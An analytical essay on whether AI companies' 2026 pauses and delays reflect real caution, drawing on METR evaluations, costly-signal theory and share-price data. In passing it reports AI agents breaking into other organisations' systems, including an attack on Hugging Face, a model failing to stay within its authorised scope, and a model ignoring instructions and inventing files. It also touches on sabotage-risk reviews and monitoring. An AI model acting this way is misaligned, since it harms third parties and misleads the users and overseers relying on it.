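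METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the pilot's findings. A company has good reason to withhold details of a weakness that still exists, because attackers or a model that reads about it could use it. That reason has less force once the company has fixed the weakness, and outsiders then need to know how serious it was.

METR tells readers how much companies' redactions matter. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. METR made a similar statement about the Hugging Face investigation. A company that removed something crucial would therefore have to accept a public note about it or persuade METR to stay silent.

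In 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was very low. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported a similar claim about models that automate research. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report as a result.

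Unlike an inspector with a legal right to enter, METR depends on the companies for access, though not for money. Wijk and colleagues admit that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### Twice as fast, while promising to slow down

In an eleven-week review of Anthropic that ended on 29 October, METR found that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

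Part of the evidence was an index that combines many test results into one score. On this index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 in a system card. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, whose training runs ended between July and October.

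Anthropic's own figure is well inside METR's range, so the company had not hidden the speed-up. But the unreleased models were important evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could still have argued that there had been one jump, with Mythos, and no lasting change of pace.

METR estimated that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in research, so if Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have risen only about 20% without AI. The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. They gave little weight to informal polls in which staff thought the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company equally.

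The doubling is uncertain because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement in real work, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Readers also cannot examine the most useful evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of it. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other companies how to go faster. That danger is real, but a company protecting its lead would make the same argument.

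METR's result makes it easier to judge how much a six-week delay slows Anthropic down. Suppose the company now progresses at twice its old pace. If it made no progress for six weeks, that year it would still make about as much progress as it used to make in 1.8 years. It would have to stop for 26 weeks to bring the year's progress down to its old pace. In reality it continues its research during the delay, so the effect is smaller. Anthropic could have delayed the run exactly as Amodei described and still be developing AI much faster than it was in 2025.

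None of this shows that Amodei's call to slow down was insincere. METR finished before the delay was due to start and before Anthropic announced the 14-day wait, so it measured the problem he described, not the effect of his remedies. If METR repeats the measurement in 2027 with the same method, the results could show whether the remedies helped.

### What inspectors still cannot confirm

The Associated Press story carried by WPXI reports the move from November to January on Amodei's word, without outside confirmation. METR was at Anthropic until three days after the prospectus first mentioned the delay, and it had access to data on training and computing. Its staff may well have seen the schedule, but they were there to measure speed. The table lists the claim about the delay and some others that inspectors could check with the right access.

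| Claim | What an inspector would need | What the company might want to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic had planned to start its run in November | Older versions of the training plan and the bookings for its computers | The size and design of the run |
| OpenAI stopped all the work it said it had in September | A complete log of jobs for those days | Its research projects |
| OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that outsiders found | Permission to repeat the attacks | Any weaknesses that remain |
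| OpenAI has understood why its agents attacked Hugging Face | The model and the records of its training | Its training methods |

The last would be difficult even if the company were willing. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the attack, so the investigators could not question it or run experiments on it. They also saw almost nothing from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the compromised service and erased the messages on it. Both steps were sensible ways to contain the danger, but they removed evidence. An inspector already on site could have asked for a copy of that evidence first.

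Anthropic's November date should be much easier to confirm, because Amodei has already published both the old month and the new one. An evaluator who had seen the plan could write "the start moved from November to January" without revealing a secret. The evaluator would need the right to publish that finding, or a contrary one, without the company's approval.

For future delays, a company could give its evaluators a dated copy of each training plan before deciding to change it. The company could still cheat by listing a start date it never meant to keep, so the evaluators should compare the plan with the computers the company had reserved and the staff it had assigned. Reserving thousands of chips for a run that nobody intended to start would be expensive.

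## Telling caution from commercial motive

An evaluator who confirmed that Anthropic had moved its training run from November to January would not know why the company had moved it. Reasons leave fewer records than schedules do, so outsiders usually have to infer them from how much money a stop loses. A company that cares only about profit will avoid a stop that loses more than the good publicity brings in. By this test, Anthropic's share price on the day of Amodei's essay is hardly evidence of sincerity, starting a training run six weeks late is weak evidence, and withholding a finished model that customers want is much better evidence.

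### Six explanations

Amodei's own explanation is caution. In his November essay, he argues that the danger from AI depends on how developers build it, including whether they hold a model back "when something looks wrong". He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. But he does not claim that caution is bad for business, and he says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice.

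Anthropic's rivals have described its caution as publicity. Axios reported that Altman accused the company of "fear-based marketing" over the restricted release of Mythos. In a leaked memo described by The Decoder, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote that Anthropic had built its story on "fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI. A few months later, OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities and gave a reason very similar to Anthropic's, which left it open to the same accusation.

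Other sceptics suspect that Anthropic restricted Mythos because it had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted it. Lee (2026) reports this suspicion in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, along with Anthropic's reply that the restriction was purely about safety. After the Mythos announcement, OpenAI sent investors a note that boasted of its own computing capacity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). A copy of the story in The Edge Singapore shows that the note also cited the analyst Ben Thompson, who had suggested that a shortage of computing power might have affected the release. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this explanation, but Anthropic's outages that spring support it. A shortage would weaken the accusation of marketing, because a company short of chips gains little from attracting more customers,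 though it could still gain from impressing investors.

A company might also cite safety to hide a disappointing model, since outsiders cannot try an unreleased model. However, companies often release disappointing models. Tech Trenches complains that for most of a year its author avoided the newest Claude model because it ignored instructions and invented files. Sometimes the fault that makes a model disappointing also makes it dangerous, as with GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope.

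Legal risk gives a company another reason to stop testing. Once its models have broken into other organisations' computers, its lawyers will want the tests to end, whatever its engineers think of the danger. The victims could sue, and a second break-in would be harder to excuse than the first. Stopping for this reason is self-interested, but it still protects people, and liability is supposed to make companies careful about harming others.

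Finally, some critics think that companies pause to win rules that would burden their rivals. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic can easily afford government tests, embedded evaluators and a 60-to-90-day wait, while a laboratory trying to catch up would pay the same with far less money. If the tests cost $50 million a year, Anthropic could cover them with seven hours of revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, but the same bill could ruin a small company. However, Amodei's law would cover only laboratories at or near the frontier, which already spend far more than that on computing, so the argument is weaker than this comparison suggests. It also explains the lobbying better than the pause, because a company's own delay doesn't burden anyone else, though it may make the company more persuasive when it asks for a law.

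Several of these explanations can be true of the same pause. A company that thinks a model is dangerous, but also has too few chips to sell it widely, can truthfully cite safety as a reason for pausing even though it gives up little by doing so. The useful question is whether the company would have paused without the commercial reason, and the table lists evidence that could help answer it.

| Main reason | What one would expect to find |
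|---|---|
| Caution | Internal warnings before the decision, and a restart that depends on specific safety work |
| Publicity | A prominent announcement of a stop that affects no finished product |
| Too few chips | Rationing of other products, and a release soon after new chips arrive |
| Poor performance | Weak internal test scores, and a model that never appears or appears much changed |
| Legal exposure | Advice from lawyers, and a stop limited to work that could harm outsiders |
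| Burden on rivals | Lobbying for rules the company already meets, and against those it does not |

### How much a stop can prove

Economists have studied a similar problem in hiring. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) summarises Michael Spence's 1973 model, in which employers can see applicants' education but not their ability. In the model, education reveals ability only if getting it is so much harder for less able applicants that they do not bother to pretend. An act of this kind is called a costly signal.

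In a hypothetical group of 200 AI companies, 100 sincerely care about safety and 100 do not. If 60 of the sincere companies and 40 of the insincere ones pause, seeing a company pause raises the chance that it is sincere from 50% to only 60%. If the pause is so expensive that only 10 of the insincere companies make it, while 60 of the sincere ones still do, the chance rises to about 86% (60 of 70).

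| Sincere companies that pause | Insincere companies that pause | Chance that a company is sincere if it pauses | Chance that it is sincere if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |
| 20% | 2% | 91% | 45% |

A high cost also deters sincere companies, which the lower rows take into account. A very expensive pause is strong evidence of sincerity, but a company that does not make one may still be sincere. Careful readers of the same announcement can also disagree because they start with different views of how many companies are sincere. Someone who thinks only one in five is sincere would put the chance that this company is sincere at 60% after the pause in the second row, while a more trusting person would put it at 86%.

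A six-week delay loses a sincere company and an insincere one about the same revenue, but the sincere company also gains safety that it values. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) points out that in signalling theory, rational agents take only actions they expect to benefit from overall. Suppose a delay costs $500 million and brings $300 million worth of good publicity. A company that values the extra safety at $400 million comes out $200 million ahead, so it delays. A company that places no value on safety would lose $200 million, so it does not. If the publicity were worth $600 million, both companies would delay, and outsiders couldn't tell from the delay which one values safety.

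Public praise for pauses and other precautions can therefore make them a worse guide to a company's motives. If Amodei's "race to the top" succeeds, more companies will take precautions, which would be good for safety, but some of them will care only about the praise.

### What makes a stop costly and visible

CSET, a centre at Georgetown, has applied this theory to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender would suffer political, reputational or financial harm if it backed down. It distinguishes four kinds, and the companies have taken measures of each kind.

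A company constrains itself when it makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Anthropic's old promise to pause was one example, but the company withstood the embarrassment of dropping it. Nine months later, it sold shares at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*.

Sunk costs are those a company pays up front, such as Anthropic's spending on restricted computing clusters. CSET calls a cost reducible if a company pays it up front but can earn it back later. Research on making models easier to understand is an example, and much alignment work probably is too, because customers also want models that follow instructions.

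Installment costs fall in the future, often repeatedly. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to every new frontier model. OpenAI's expanded monitoring is also a continuing cost, although the extra 20% of computing applies only to the work it monitors, as Heath (2026) notes in *Will Anthropic slow down?*. Repeated costs are useful to outsiders because a company has to keep bearing them after press coverage ends, and an evaluator has many chances to catch it skipping one.

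Stopping costs a company the most when it has a finished model, customers want it, and a rival is selling something similar. Anthropic was in this position for part of the time it withheld Mythos Preview, although its shortage of chips would have limited sales anyway. Starting pretraining late costs less, and so does shelving one model while launching another, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

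*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that promises in this field are often too complex to judge, and suggests also looking at the signals companies give in their ordinary business. Anthropic's August freeze on new product features is one such signal. A stop that someone else can confirm is also more convincing if the company does little to advertise it. Partly for this reason, the four months without a public Mythos were better evidence of caution than the six-week delay. Tech Trenches observes that Amodei first mentioned the four months long afterwards, in a defensive post, whereas the six-week delay came with an essay and proposals for a law.

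Companies have some reason not to fake a pause, because they could lose people's trust. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Afterimage argued that Amodei would not sacrifice that trust for so small a gain unless Anthropic were within a few months of building superintelligence. If that is right, fear of losing trust will restrain a company least when it is close to building superintelligence, which is also when a false pause would be most dangerous.

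### Delays at Meta and Google

A safety pause is also weaker evidence of caution if companies often delay models for ordinary reasons. Software is often late, and a company that is already behind schedule can call the delay a precaution without delaying the release any further.

In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. That reason is plausible, since a Meta model had been involved in one of that summer's break-ins. Zuckerberg used the delay to suggest that companies can look after safety without an industry-wide slowdown, while Amodei used his company's delay to argue for a law. Either man could be sincere. Executives can fit a delay to almost any political argument, so a delay that helps an executive's argument is poor evidence of a hidden motive.

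The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in October that Google had shelved a model called Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google kept releasing smaller models in its Flash line and announced the more powerful Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Outsiders would have seen the same sequence if Gemini 3.5 Pro had failed a safety test, if it had scored badly, or if Argon had been ready sooner than expected. Google's internal test results would show which of these happened.

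### Anthropic's shares on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose $14.57 on the day of Amodei's essay and closed at $106.45, according to WPXI. Tech Trenches acknowledges that index funds were buying the shares that day but still concludes that "the market did not read six weeks as a cost". The prices do not support even this cautious conclusion. The table shows the main price movements in the first two weeks of trading.

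| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's shares | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 | First day of trading, after an offer price of $83 |
| 25 November | Fell as low as $73.85 | None listed |
| 27 November | Rose about 11% | Addition to an MSCI index approaching |
| 30 November | Rose 15.9% to $106.45 | Amodei's essay; MSCI addition at the close |
| 3 December | Rose 8.3% to $121.04 | Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq 100 |

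The German market report *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) gives the low of 25 November and the figures for 3 December. A share price this volatile can rise 16% without any single cause. Economists normally measure the effect of an announcement by comparing the day's movement with months of earlier trading. The essay came out on Anthropic's seventh day on the market, so there were no months of earlier trading to use.

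The index change is an obvious competing cause. MSCI compiles lists of shares that many funds copy, and these funds had to buy Anthropic once it joined. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) linked the change to Friday's rise and to a further gain of more than 3% before trading opened on Monday. Tech Trenches puts the rise on Monday morning at about 7%, so more than half of the day's gain came later, nearer the close, when index funds usually buy. The rest of the market rose too, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports a 1.45% gain for the Nasdaq Composite.

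But index buying may not explain the rise either. MSCI had announced the change about ten days earlier, so traders could have bought in advance. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that SpaceX shares fell by nearly 7% the day they joined the Nasdaq 100. Without knowing how much the index change alone would have moved Anthropic's shares, nobody can subtract it to find the effect of the essay. After allowing for the market's own gain of about 1.5%, the essay's effect would be a rise of about 9% if the index change added 5%, or a fall of about 6% if it added 20%.

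The size of the rise is also evidence that the essay was not its main cause. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, so a gain of $14.57 a share added roughly $260 billion. That is nearly four times its annualized third-quarter revenue, far more than a six-week delay could be worth. The prospectus, available to investors since October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The essay added the exact months, the 14-day wait and the proposals for a law. OpenAI published its own call for limits on superintelligence the same day as the essay.

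Minute-by-minute prices would help, because a jump just after publication would be harder to attribute to funds buying at the close. A comparison with other shares that MSCI added on the same day would also help. Even then, a rise caused by the essay would show only that investors liked it, perhaps because they expected safer models, favourable laws or more customers. It would not show why Amodei wrote it.

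### How companies talk about danger, and what it does to the public

Researchers have studied the words companies use more than the effect of those words. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, analysed 454 documents that OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025, including 424 articles from its website. They counted words from 75 groups of related terms and read the articles that mentioned ethics. Sixteen of the 424 articles (3.8%) used the word "ethics" or a variant. In 2024, website articles mentioned safety 687 times, risk 386 times and ethics 7 times. The article with the most mentions of ethics announced a new compliance officer and used the word in his previous job title at Uber.

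Mentions of safety had risen more than tenfold since 2022, when there were 64. These are raw counts, so part of the increase may come from OpenAI publishing more. Wilfley and colleagues discuss the possibility of ethics-washing, in which a company uses ethical language for its reputation without letting it limit decisions. Their counts show which words OpenAI preferred, but a company can deal with unfairness or privacy without using the word "ethics", and it can talk often about safety without being sincere. The documents also end a year before OpenAI's pauses of 2026.

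A related term, safetywashing, means presenting greater ability as greater safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) examines how this happens with test scores. A more capable model may do better on a test of truthfulness just because it knows more facts, and its developer can then report the score as progress on safety. The paper gives public relations as one cause, and recommends that developers claim an improvement in safety only when it goes beyond what greater ability would bring. The same standard could apply to a pause. A six-week pause to protect model weights from theft would easily meet it, because that work does not make the model more capable. Using the time to make the model follow instructions better would be a harder case, since that also improves the product.

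There is little evidence on whether safety announcements make people trust a company more or think its products more powerful. Three studies come near the question:

- *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention human extinction. None was a company statement.
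- *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. They had chosen to attend, so they may differ from the general public, and the talk was not about a company's decision to stop.
- *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people whether they trusted the makers of large language models to put safety over profits. It combined the answers with others, including whether people trusted developers to control their AI.

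Averaging the two answers would hide an important effect. A company that announces "we stopped because our model escaped" might convince people both that it means well and that it has lost control. Both answers could then change a great deal while their average stayed the same.

The missing study would randomly assign people to four groups and show each group a different version of one announcement about an imaginary company. One version would say that the company had delayed a model for safety, another that it had delayed the model because it was short of chips, and a third would give no reason for the delay. The fourth would describe the model without any delay. Everyone would then say how capable they thought the model was, whether they trusted the company's motives and its control, and whether they would pay for the product. Detecting a difference between 50% and 55% with reasonable confidence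 would take about 1,600 people in each group, or 6,400 in all.

If the safety version made the model seem more capable than the chip-shortage version did, sceptics would have direct evidence that warnings can work as advertising. The researchers should repeat the study with people who buy software for large companies, because they bring in far more money than the average member of the public and may be harder to impress.
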